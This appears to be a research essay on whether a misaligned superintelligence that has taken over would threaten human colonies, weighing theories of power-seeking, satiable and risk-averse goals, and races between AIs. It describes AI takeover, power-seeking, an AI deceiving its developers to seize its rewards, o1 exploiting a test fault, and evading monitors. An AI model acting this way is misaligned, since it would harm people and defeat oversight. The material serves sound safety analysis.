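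Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that comparing acts two at a time is the wrong test. Suppose a system has ten plans and nine of them begin with collecting energy from other stars. Even if each plan is as likely as any other to beat a given rival, the best plan begins with collecting energy nine times out of ten. The bias Gallow describes towards acts that leave more choices open accounts for part of this effect. The strength of the effect depends on how many plans need energy from distant stars, and especially from the poor worlds among them.

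A deeper objection is that real goals probably have more structure than Sia's. A system that likes paperclips will value a world with a trillion and one paperclips almost exactly as much as a world with a trillion. Gallow's random draw sets Sia's desire for each of these worlds independently. If we drew only from goals that always value having more of something that takes matter to make, nearly all of them would favour expansion. Gallow agrees that his probability distribution is the right thing to challenge, but he asks critics to say which one they would use instead. The answer would depend on how training forms goals, which none of these proofs covers.

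### Four meanings of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks instrumental convergence contains some truth and tries to state it with fewer assumptions. His agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that can bring about a wider range of lotteries has more power. Tarsney draws goals at random too, but he requires only that the draw favours no particular outcome, rules out no pattern of values and produces no agents that value all outcomes equally. The values of different outcomes may be related.

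"Wider range" can mean several things, and the result depends on which meaning we choose.

| Position A gives more power than position B if | What an agent with random goals does when it must choose |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |
| A also offers small changes in every direction from each of B's lotteries | It almost certainly chooses A |
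| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A also offers small changes in every direction from each of B's lotteries, once we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Only the definition in the second row makes the choice nearly certain. Tarsney thinks energy, money and computing power may give an agent this kind of power, because they help with almost any end, but he warns that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. An agent would accept a small enough risk to get such power. Tarsney doesn't calculate how small, so his result doesn't show that the agent would send a probe to a particular star to get more energy.

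Stripping a colony's planet doesn't meet the definition in any case, because the system loses an outcome it could have brought about before, the one in which the colony lives. The definitions in the last two rows might still apply, because the system could lose one outcome and gain many others. In that case we could conclude only that a random system is at least as likely to strip the planet as to leave it, or perhaps somewhat more likely.

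Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents tend to choose. In one example, there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, which leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, where it can be certain of a perfect outcome, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. We can't say which position gives more power until we know which kind of agent is more common.

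Tarsney thinks the results become more useful when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make that attractive, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or seeking it has serious drawbacks. This is a reason to expect a takeover, but a much weaker reason to expect a campaign against colonies afterwards, because power in Tarsney's sense is an ability. A system that can overpower a colony at any time has that ability even if it leaves the colonists alone. The definitions therefore support building the probes, and perhaps stationing one nearby, more clearly than they support using them.

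Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who are all so meek that each would go along with any topping the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects rivalry when agents want different things and won't give way. But colonists who can't interfere with the system don't reduce its power, unless they are able to build a rival AI.

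### How much power is enough?

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that things such as power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. The third is that such agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control. Money would help most people, and most people pursue some of it, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because people have other values that hold them back. Evidence for the weaker claims therefore doesn't establish the strongest one, which the argument for catastrophe depends on.

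Misalignment alone doesn't supply the missing step either, since a system could be misaligned merely by valuing green tea slightly too much. Thorstad says that catastrophe would require a system that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or one that wants something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. He doubts that training will produce such systems, and he argues that broadly trained systems will make fewer gross errors about what their designers want. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since what a model says in conversation may differ from what it does when it has the means to act.

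Even Thorstad's strongest claim is too weak to show that a system would pursue a distant colony. A system could permanently disempower everyone on Earth, carry out its project there and never send anything to Mars. To threaten a distant colony for the colony's resources, it would have to keep seeking more after securing Earth, until it reached worlds that added almost nothing. Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney don't show that it would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do, but only for a system that can always use more resources and doesn't mind how long they take to arrive.

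## Could limited, satisfied or impatient goals keep it near home?

Not every goal gives a system reason to keep expanding. Five kinds could take away some or all of its reason to leave home.

A *satiable goal* can be fully met with limited resources, so having more adds nothing. A *satisficing* system would do better with more, but it stops looking once it has a plan that is good enough, like someone who rents the first decent flat they see. A *local goal* concerns a single place, such as keeping one city exactly as it is. *Impatience* means valuing results less the later they arrive, and a yearly discount rate measures how fast the value falls. A *risk-averse* system prefers a modest but certain result to a gamble with a better average result.

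If a system had one of these goals and nothing else, and took no steps to protect what it had, colonies at different distances would fare roughly like this:

| Kind of goal | Mars | A star ten light years away | Another galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Safe if the goal needs only a small part of the solar system | Safe unless the goal needs more than one star | Safe unless the goal needs more than one galaxy |
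| Satisficing | Depends on which adequate plan the system picks | Probably safe, since few adequate plans need to go so far | Almost certainly safe |
| Local, concerning only Earth | At risk as a source of material | At risk only if it can send something useful back | Safe |
| Impatient, at 10 percent a year | At risk | At risk, after a delay | Safe |
| Averse to risk | Little to gain from it, so safe unless it looks dangerous | The same | The same |

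A goal that can be satisfied may still require a lot of resources. A system whose goal used up all of our solar system, and no more, would dismantle Mars but leave Proxima Centauri alone.

### One unsatisfied preference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that such limits would hold. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an agent with both satiable and insatiable wants is insatiable overall. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface for oxygen, but people on land don't stockpile it. Most of those people would still accept an easy chance to become much richer or to improve the world. Similarly, an AI could fulfil nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant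 and still have a use for the rest of the universe if even one goal could not be satisfied.

The open goal can have very little weight. Suppose a system mainly wants a particular car to be red, an example that Yudkowsky and Soares use. It scores 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't. It also has some other use for resources, which adds a millionth of *R*, the share of the reachable resources that it has put to that use:

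score = (1 if the car is red, otherwise 0) + 0.000001 × *R*

The system scores almost exactly 1 if it paints the car and stops, and 1.000001 if it then uses everything within reach. Once the car is red, only *R* can still change the score, so *R*, with a millionth of the weight, determines what the system does with every star it can reach.

The system might stay home if expanding puts its red car at risk. For example, machines sent to other stars might drift from their original goal and return as rivals. If *p* is the chance that the system loses its red car by expanding, the expected score from expanding is 1 − *p* + 0.000001. That beats the score of 1 for staying home only if *p* is below one in a million, so a risk of one in a hundred thousand would keep the system home.

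The limit is far stricter for a single colony. If each of the roughly four billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate are reachable has a hundred billion stars like the Sun, Mars holds about 10⁻²⁷ of the reachable matter, and taking it raises the score by about 10⁻³³. A 10⁻³² chance of harm to the car would outweigh that gain. Nobody could estimate a risk so finely, so in practice the system would do whatever seemed safer for the car. This could still be bad for the colonists if the system thought they might become a threat.

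The small preference could also favour staying home. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mentions in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that some AIs might dislike change or have no interest in rapid industrial growth. If our system also lost two millionths of a point for disturbing other worlds, it would stay home. Greenblatt doesn't think this makes a huge difference, because a system could kill people as a side effect of whatever else it did. But it does mean that one unsatisfied preference isn't always enough to make a system expand, because its unsatisfied preferences have to favour using more matter on balance.

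A system could also combine its goals in ways other than adding them. Suppose its score is the lower of two numbers, one for the car, which can't exceed 1, and one for paperclips, which can grow without limit. Once there are enough paperclips to bring the second number up to 1, more of them change nothing, so the combined goal is satiable even though the paperclip goal alone is not. If the score is instead the product of the two numbers, every extra paperclip counts. A system could also rank its goals strictly and use paperclips only to break ties. It would then expand if that carried no risk at all to the car, and otherwise stay home.

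In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably have at least one open-ended preference. He expects training to produce goals that nobody chose, with perhaps a hundred pieces, and thinks one piece would probably cover so much of the world that a little more energy always helps. If each piece had only a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, and the chances were independent, there would be a 99.4 percent chance that at least one was. But the chances might not be independent, because training that consisted entirely of short tasks with a definite end could limit every piece. Yudkowsky answers that a goal covering everything the system knows about is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort, so training is more likely to find it. He offers no experimental evidence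 for this.

### Certainty and defence

A system with a single goal could still find uses for more resources after achieving it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system whose only goal was to make a car red would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it could always check again. It could also build defences in case distant aliens turned up in millions of years and tried to paint the car blue.

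The value of checking falls quickly. If each independent inspection halves the remaining doubt, a hundred inspections reduce it to below 10⁻³⁰, and the next can remove only half of that. A system with no other use for its resources would carry on, but the slightest drawback to further checking would stop it. It could complete a hundred inspections without expanding to Mars, let alone another star.

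Defence is a better reason to expand, because the amount needed depends on the attacker. A few stars' worth of weapons might be useless against an opponent that held a whole galaxy, so a system that wanted only to protect one car could have reason to take as much as a paperclip maximiser would. This reason is stronger the more likely the system thinks an attack is. The system also has to care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an attack a million years away would have practically no effect on its decisions.

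Defence and supply are also the main reasons a system with a local goal would travel. A system that cared only about the state of Earth could still strip Mars for materials to use at home. Supplies from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would take at least 2.5 million years to arrive, so the system would go there only to guard against attack.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system which needed only a few solar systems might still wipe out humanity, even if it didn't need to, because it would start its work on Earth and the nearest materials would be the easiest to use. This argument applies mainly to Earth. If the system could get all it needed from Earth and Mercury, a settlement on Mars would not be in the way.

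### Would it stay satisfied?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that making an AI a satisficer, which settles for a good enough result instead of trying to get as much as possible, offers little protection. In his example, a satisficer accepts any plan that is expected to make at least nine paperclips, such as a 90 percent chance of making ten. A *maximiser* always chooses the plan with the highest expected number, so in the same position it does at least as well as a satisficer. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code can therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, and this may be easier than working out a complicated plan of its own.

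The argument shows that becoming a maximiser is good enough for a satisficer, but a satisficer doesn't need the best plan. If it already expects nine paperclips without changing itself, it has no reason to change. Several plans will often be good enough, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one the system picks. Commenters on the post raised both points.

BruceyB, another commenter, described a case in which the satisficer does have to change. Sally, who also wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 and misses her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one. She would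 not need to do this if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance instead of making each choice separately, because she would plan to refuse the nine. But then she would be acting as a maximiser anyway, at least on this show.

The dispute is partly about what "satisficer" means. A gamble with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer can accept it, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. A maximiser with a capped goal, which values only the first nine paperclips, would refuse. It has no reason to build an uncapped successor, because the successor would take gambles like this one. The capped system could still use a lot of matter to make sure it has its nine paperclips, which is the certainty problem again.

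Careless delegation may be the greater danger to colonists. A satisficer might build self-copying paperclip machines to make sure it meets its target, and never instruct them to stop. These machines could be dangerous even if they weren't intelligent.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about effort. A very lazy person who could create a tireless servant to do all the work would probably do so. This argument works for a system that dislikes its own effort, but not for one that dislikes anyone making an effort on its behalf, since that system would gain nothing by delegating.

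Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could train such a preference deeply enough. They expect training to produce "something like a surface patch" that would make the system behave lazily in situations like those it trained on but wouldn't survive as it became more capable and modified itself. They think a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They say their analogies about lazy people are simplifications of this reason. Their case against lazy AI therefore depends on a prediction about what training will find, which they base on their reading of past research rather than a measurement.

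### What impatience does to distance

At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a result that arrives after *t* years is worth *e*^(−0.1*t*) times as much as the same result now. The table is based on a one-year trip to Mars and travel at half the speed of light to all other destinations.

| Destination | Years to arrive | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1 | 90 percent |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 | 43 percent |
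| A star 20 light years away | 40 | 2 percent |
| A star 100 light years away | 200 | 2 parts in a billion |
| The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away | 5 million | effectively none |

Impatience protects a distant colony less than these figures suggest, because a reward discounted to two parts in a billion of its value can still exceed the energy spent to get it. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, launching a one-tonne probe with the fuel its fusion rocket needs to stop takes about 0.00015 seconds of the Sun's output. A Sun-like star enclosed by a swarm of solar collectors would supply energy for billions of years, and at this discount rate the whole supply is worth ten years of output on the day it begins. If the trip to a star 100 light years away takes 200 years and building the swarm takes 31, that supply is worth about 0.03 seconds of the Sun's output today, or about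 200 times the energy needed to launch the probe.

The break-even distance for a probe of this kind is about 1,500 light years at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, 125 light years at 10 percent, and 11 light years at 50 percent. All three distances fall far short of another galaxy.

Even these distances limit only a single journey. Once machines have enclosed a star 100 light years away, they can send a probe to the next one with the same resources and a similar delay, so if the first trip was worth making, the second is too. Stars near the Sun are typically about five light years apart, so the system could cross the Milky Way in short steps, but it would have no reason to cross the gap to Andromeda. Ordinary impatience would therefore protect colonists in other galaxies, if there ever are any, but would only delay what happens to those around other stars in this one.

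A much more impatient system might not build a swarm at all. If it cared only about the next hour, construction that took 31 years would be worthless to it.

Impatience is also bad for people close to the system. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, but he says a system that cared about them slightly might still refuse the delay, partly because of impatience. A system that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would lose about 0.8 percent of everything it values by waiting a month. A patient system that expects to use the resources for billions of years would lose a tiny fraction of that. So if the system has any reason to spare people, a colony on Mars is less safe if the system is impatient.

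### A system that avoids risk

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be averse to risk in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They recommend a form called constant absolute risk aversion. In their main example, resources worth *w* dollars have a value of

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

which rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it. A system with this goal would rather have a 51 percent chance of $394 than a 50 percent chance of the whole universe. The first option is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−3.94)), or just over 0.5, and the second can't be worth more than 0.5. People could then pay a misaligned system to cooperate, and at this level of risk aversion the pay would come to about ten cents a day.

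The proposal is meant to prevent a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it fails for a system so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed, because people can't offer it anything more certain. If such a system took power, the formula implies that it would have little to gain from colonies. A system with only $10,000 of resources could add at most *e*^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, to its score by acquiring everything else in the universe. It would refuse to try if its chance of losing what it had were any greater than that.

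Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, this system has no obvious reason to rewrite itself. Its choices satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, so nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. The usual argument that gambles become acceptable when repeated many times also fails, because if this system dislikes each of several independent gambles, it dislikes taking them all.

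But a risk-averse system also cares a great deal about preventing bad outcomes. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of a system that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If red paperclips could appear around other stars, it would have a reason to keep watch there or to destroy anyone who might make them.

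Thornley and MacAskill also describe a system that values human welfare and avoids risk in this way. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse, and a surviving colony would leave that chance open. They therefore advise AI companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

Impatience can make a system less interested in far-off dangers, but risk aversion by itself does not. A risk-averse system that had all it needed would leave a colony alone if it seemed harmless, but a colony that seemed dangerous could be worse off than if it faced a system that tolerated risk.

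### Would such a system have taken over at all?

The limits that could keep a system near home also give it less reason to seize power. Greenblatt expects most kinds of impatience to make takeover less likely, because much of the value may be gone by the time the system succeeds. He also expects impatient systems to be more willing to accept deals with people. Systems that avoid risk would also have less reason to seize power, according to Thornley and MacAskill's argument about payment.

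In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen argues for giving AIs what they want when it is easy to provide. For example, if an AI wants a high score from whoever grades its work, developers can easily record one. Mallen thinks they should, as long as they don't catch the AI doing anything dangerous and the practice doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. He compares this to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can eat without stealing.

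Developers would first experiment to find a reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99 percent chance of its favourite outcome among those that take few resources to provide. If the AI were 95 percent sure of receiving the reward, it would gain by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.95). This assumes that all its unintended preferences can be satisfied with few resources.

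Mallen names several limits to this method. The AI might not believe the offer, or might overestimate its chances of taking over. Some preferences are not easy to satisfy, such as a desire for rewards that bring long-term power, or preferences about distant or future events that developers can't control. Satisfying the easy preferences can also give the others more influence. If 90 percent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is ambitious, satisfying the first part leaves an AI that acts mostly on its ambitions, although it would still be reluctant to get caught. Mallen doesn't think the method works indefinitely, since systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control.

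Limited goals should be less common among systems that have taken over than among misaligned systems in general, because systems with such goals are less likely to take over. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all powerful misaligned systems have limited goals, and that one in ten of these takes over, compared with one in two of the rest. Of every hundred powerful misaligned systems, five with limited goals and 25 without them would take over, so only one in six takeovers would involve a system with limited goals.

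A misaligned superintelligence could have limited goals. Mallen discusses a scenario by Ajeya Cotra in which an AI called Alex wants rewards and sometimes deceives its developers to get them. Each time they catch and punish it, training favours versions that are harder to catch, until Alex is confident enough to seize control of its own rewards. It could then give itself the highest score using little hardware. Whether it would go after a colony on Mars would depend on how much protection it wanted for that hardware.

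### Does training produce limited goals?

The best evidence concerns risk aversion. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk when little was at stake, then offered it gambles with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 percent of the time before training. Afterwards it did so about 70 percent of the time with the two most effective methods, which trained it on worked examples, and 39 percent with the least effective one. Some of the learned caution therefore carried over across 98 orders of magnitude in stakes. But Zhang and colleagues say that a model that still gambles about three times in ten is not a reliable safeguard.

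Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method. They wrote a short first-person description of a risk-averse character, including a sentence about extra money and computing power mattering less and less. They then trained four models, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they always had it in front of them. On problems with a changed format, the best version of each Qwen model trained this way chose as intended 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained with older methods. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and failed every problem in which the correct choice was close.

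The training in this study also strengthened all four models' stated preference for immediate reward, which it was not meant to do. This suggests that risk aversion and impatience may occur together, at least in models' stated preferences. But both studies used imaginary gambles and models that had no power to take over anything, so they don't show what a superintelligence that already had enough would do with a distant star.

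There is less evidence about satiable goals. Mallen described his proposal to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and offered to donate money according to its choices. It generally denied having the kind of preferences he was looking for. He doesn't know how far to believe it, since a model may deny a preference that it thinks its developers would disapprove of.

Yudkowsky points to signs that training pushes models the other way. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy, and made the copy output the answer. He attributes this persistence to training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems, which teaches it to notice errors, back up and try something else. But a model can persist at a set task without having an unlimited goal, just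 as a person can work very hard to finish a job and then go home.

Companies have reason to prefer persistent systems, because these can do more valuable work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He says the company that made it would count it as a failure and build another AI.

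## What changes if several superintelligent systems compete?

If a takeover leaves several systems with some power each, rather than the single system in control assumed so far, a colony's survival could depend on whichever system has the most expansive goals. Even if one system were content with a single star, a more ambitious one could still threaten the colony.

### One expanding system is enough

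In the same essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that other companies would keep building besides the one in his story whose AI escaped into the woods. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. He sees no natural course of development that would produce many different superintelligences, all content to leave some sunlight uncaptured. He compares this to human history, in which many people lived contentedly in huts and never asked why the stars burn, but humanity still spread across the land and worked out the answer because not everybody was content. He proposes instead an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence.

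This version of the argument applies while people are still building AIs. If a satisfied system took power first and prevented anyone from building another, the process would end. But that would require policing every computer on every inhabited world, and an AI that wanted only its solar panel wouldn't make that effort.

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research extend the argument beyond the takeover. If several AI systems hold some power and some of them want rapid industrial expansion, he expects that expansion unless the systems coordinate or the others actively fight the ones that expand. Suppose ten systems each hold a tenth of the solar system, and only one sends probes to other stars. By the time it has taken a thousand stars like the Sun, it holds 99.9 percent of everything the ten own. The restraint of the other nine might still protect a colony on Mars, if Mars is in their share,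 but it would not protect a colony at another star.

Selection of this kind favours systems that expand quickly, whether or not they are hostile. An instruction to go around inhabited worlds would take up almost no room in a probe's memory, so a system that cared slightly about people could expand almost as fast as an indifferent one, giving up only the few worlds where people live. The selection argument is therefore a good reason to expect something to reach a distant colony, but a weaker reason to expect it to destroy the colony.

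### How a short delay becomes expensive

Competition between AI systems could lead them to kill people even if they cared slightly about human survival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs acting together would lose almost nothing by slowing down enough to keep people alive. But if they are fighting each other, a system that moves a few days faster could end up with a much larger share of the resources. It might then seize what people need to live, or industrialise so quickly that it ruins their habitat. Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and thought it more likely than a completely indifferent AI killing people for their resources. He based this ranking on judgement and did not offer a model.

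The effect depends on the speed of growth. In a simple example, systems A and B start with equal amounts of industry, which doubles every *d* days until they have used up all the material within reach. If B pauses for 30 days to move people to safety and A doesn't, A ends up with 2^(30/*d*) times as much industry as B.

| Time for industry to double | A's industry compared with B's | A's final share | B's final share |
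|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 51 percent | 49 percent |
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 52 percent | 48 percent |
| 2 weeks | 4.4 times | 82 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 days | 1,024 times | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury has a doubling time of roughly seven months. The two-week figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that the economy might be doubling that fast within this century. At that rate, B would lose nearly two thirds of what it would otherwise have had by being kind for a month, and A could then use its larger industry to take the rest.

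The pause in this example protects people on Earth from the heat and pollution of rapid industry, which would kill them. Sparing a colony on Mars would hardly slow either system down. The colony would still be in danger, because if one system left Mars alone, the other could use it.

Suppose a system gains 3 points by taking Mars, its competitor loses 3, and each values the colony's survival at 1 point. If both leave Mars alone, each scores 1. If only one takes it, that system scores 3 and the other scores −3. If both try to take it and end up splitting it, each scores 0. Each system does better by taking Mars whatever the other does, so the colony dies even though both would have preferred to leave it alone. If they valued the colony at 4 points instead, neither would want to move first, but each would still take its half if it expected the other to attack. The colony would then survive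 only if each system trusted the other to hold back.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why a system's slight motivation to keep people alive might not save them: an industrial race, impatience, and the system's failure to act sensibly on its own preferences. He guesses that the combined chance of these reasons defeating such a motivation is around 20 percent.

### Hanson's race between the stars

A race for material inside the solar system ends when it runs out. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race that continues from star to star. Hanson wanted to explain why we see no aliens, so his colonists could be any kind of being, including machines.

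In his model, useful places such as stars are *oases* in a desert of nearly empty space. A *seed* lands at an oasis, builds up its resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it. The colonists have varied goals, they act independently, and technology has stopped improving. The number of new oases that each occupied oasis can expect to supply at the frontier is

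*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources available for launching seeds, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. The colonists choose how long to stay, how far and how fast to send their seeds, and how well to protect them against dust. If a seed travels a distance *x* and the time from one landing to the next is *T*, the frontier advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier are those whose choices give the highest possible *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

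Hanson shows that competition at the frontier must drive *G*, the average number of seeds from each oasis that survive, down to exactly 1. If two survived, some colonists could pull ahead by launching earlier with fewer resources, so that only a little more than one survived. Others could then pull ahead of them in the same way. Eventually each oasis uses all its resources to produce one successor, even if it launches a million seeds. Protecting seeds also becomes extremely useful. When the risk per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed to its square root, so a million tougher seeds do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

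A system that stopped to protect a human settlement, or for any other purpose, would fall behind this frontier. In his later account, Hanson describes frontier colonists as "rapacious and hardscrapple". They have no luxuries, and they use up each oasis as fast as they can without caring what happens to it after their seeds have left. Colonists behind the frontier find the best places already occupied, so they try poorer ones. But they won't accept growth below some minimum rate, so some places are never worth stopping at.

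Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The rare untouched sapling then has few competitors in a large, quiet region. A colony on a poor, icy body might be such a sapling, but the quiet may not last. Hanson later pointed out that if even a few colonists stay behind at scattered oases, they can develop those places and resettle the region around them, so nearly all the oases would fill up.

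He also expects an occupied oasis to be fairly safe from conquest, because sending an invasion force between stars takes far more resources than the invader would gain. This is less reassuring for human colonists, since he assumes that everyone has nearly the same technology. Destroying a colony with long-range weapons might take few enough resources to be practical, but the attacker would not gain the colony's own. A system that only wanted to win the race would have little reason to do this unless it feared what the colony might build.

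Hanson's model fits a race between misaligned AIs better the more generations of seeds there are. He assumes that seeds have to stop often, so selection has many generations to work. If seeds can fly straight from the solar system to their targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, there are hardly any generations. Machines can also check copies of their goals against each other to prevent drift, so the variety that selection requires would have to come from different systems launching at the start. Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. His 1998 paper doesn't estimate what share of the resources the race would burn.

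### Agreement, or a quick winner

Competing systems have a reason not to race each other. If two equal systems each use half of their resources trying to get ahead, they end up level again, with less than they started with. Both would do better to divide everything at the start.

Timing might prevent rival systems from reaching an agreement. Hanson argues that while the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, richer and better-armed forces can overtake anyone who breaks away early. Once growth slows, pursuers lose most of that advantage, and the speed of light makes it hard to influence a receding frontier. Rivals would therefore have to agree before their probes left. They might do this by inspecting each other's probes and building the terms into the probes' goals, but a system that could hide a few probes would be tempted to cheat.

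A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expected AIs to make a deal unless their preferences were completely opposed. They could split the universe and the gains from dismantling Earth's biosphere, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another commenter compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while taking other people's land, and expected the AIs' conflict to end in a settlement. A third replied that AIs could trade with humans too, and that coordination might be no easier for AIs than for people.

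In a race, one indifferent competitor can destroy a colony, but if the systems agreed on who owns what, one that cared slightly about the colony could be enough to save it. It could ask for the colony's star as part of its share and give up another star of the same kind in exchange, which the others should accept if they care only about resources. However, they would then know what it wanted and could threaten the colony to get more in return. If none of the systems cared about the colony, an agreement would only settle which of them took its world.

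Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect much of a race or drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. The table above partly supports Soares, because growth fast enough to make a month's delay ruinous also makes a month's head start overwhelming. If industry doubles every three days, a system that starts a month ahead has a thousand times as much industry as its nearest competitor and has already won. A close race in which delay is ruinous requires both fast growth and competitors that stay within a few doublings of each other. Another commenter on the essay, who thought competing groups plausible, put their chance at no more than 80 percent.

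If one system won quickly, colonists would again face a single system, with whatever goals it has. Even a close race might last only months, too short a time for anything to reach another star. The danger Christiano describes is therefore mainly to people on Earth and perhaps Mars. A race would affect colonies around other stars only if it continued outward, as in Hanson's model.

### Would either side want colonists?

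Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a transitional period. A Mars colony could be a useful ally because it would have power plants, workshops and launch sites that a system in a hurry might rather use than rebuild. But if industry doubled every two weeks, the system would soon have better machines of its own. Until then, the alliance would give rival systems a reason to bomb the colony.

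Colonists might be safer in a place that both sides had agreed to leave empty. Hanson cites an older proposal that Earth has seen no aliens because it lies in an empty border zone between alien civilisations. Two evenly matched systems might want such a zone because neither could safely let the other build there. Wild animals thrive in the strip between North and South Korea for a similar reason, although nobody created it for them. But colonists, unlike animals, could build things and take sides, so both systems might prefer the zone without them. Colonists would also lose their protection if one side became strong enough to take the zone or the two agreed to divide it.

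## Would it attack colonies to stop them building a rival AI?

People who have built one superintelligence might build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives this as a reason to expect an indifferent system to kill everyone, in addition to its use for the Sun and the living world. He grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against the first system, but thinks another superintelligence built by people could in principle be a problem for it.

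The system could respond without killing anyone, either by making everything it owns strong enough to withstand whatever people built next or by watching them closely enough to catch every attempt, even as they tried to fool its monitors. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either. He offers this judgement in a few sentences and a footnote, and doesn't estimate the resources each of the three options would take.

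A superintelligence could want to prevent rivals even if its goals were limited, whereas a drive for ever more resources depends on an open-ended goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It* that a system satisfied with one solar system might still treat people as a source of threats. That could include people with no wish to compete, because they could build an AI that did. So even a settlement on a lump of ice that the system had no use for could be a target.

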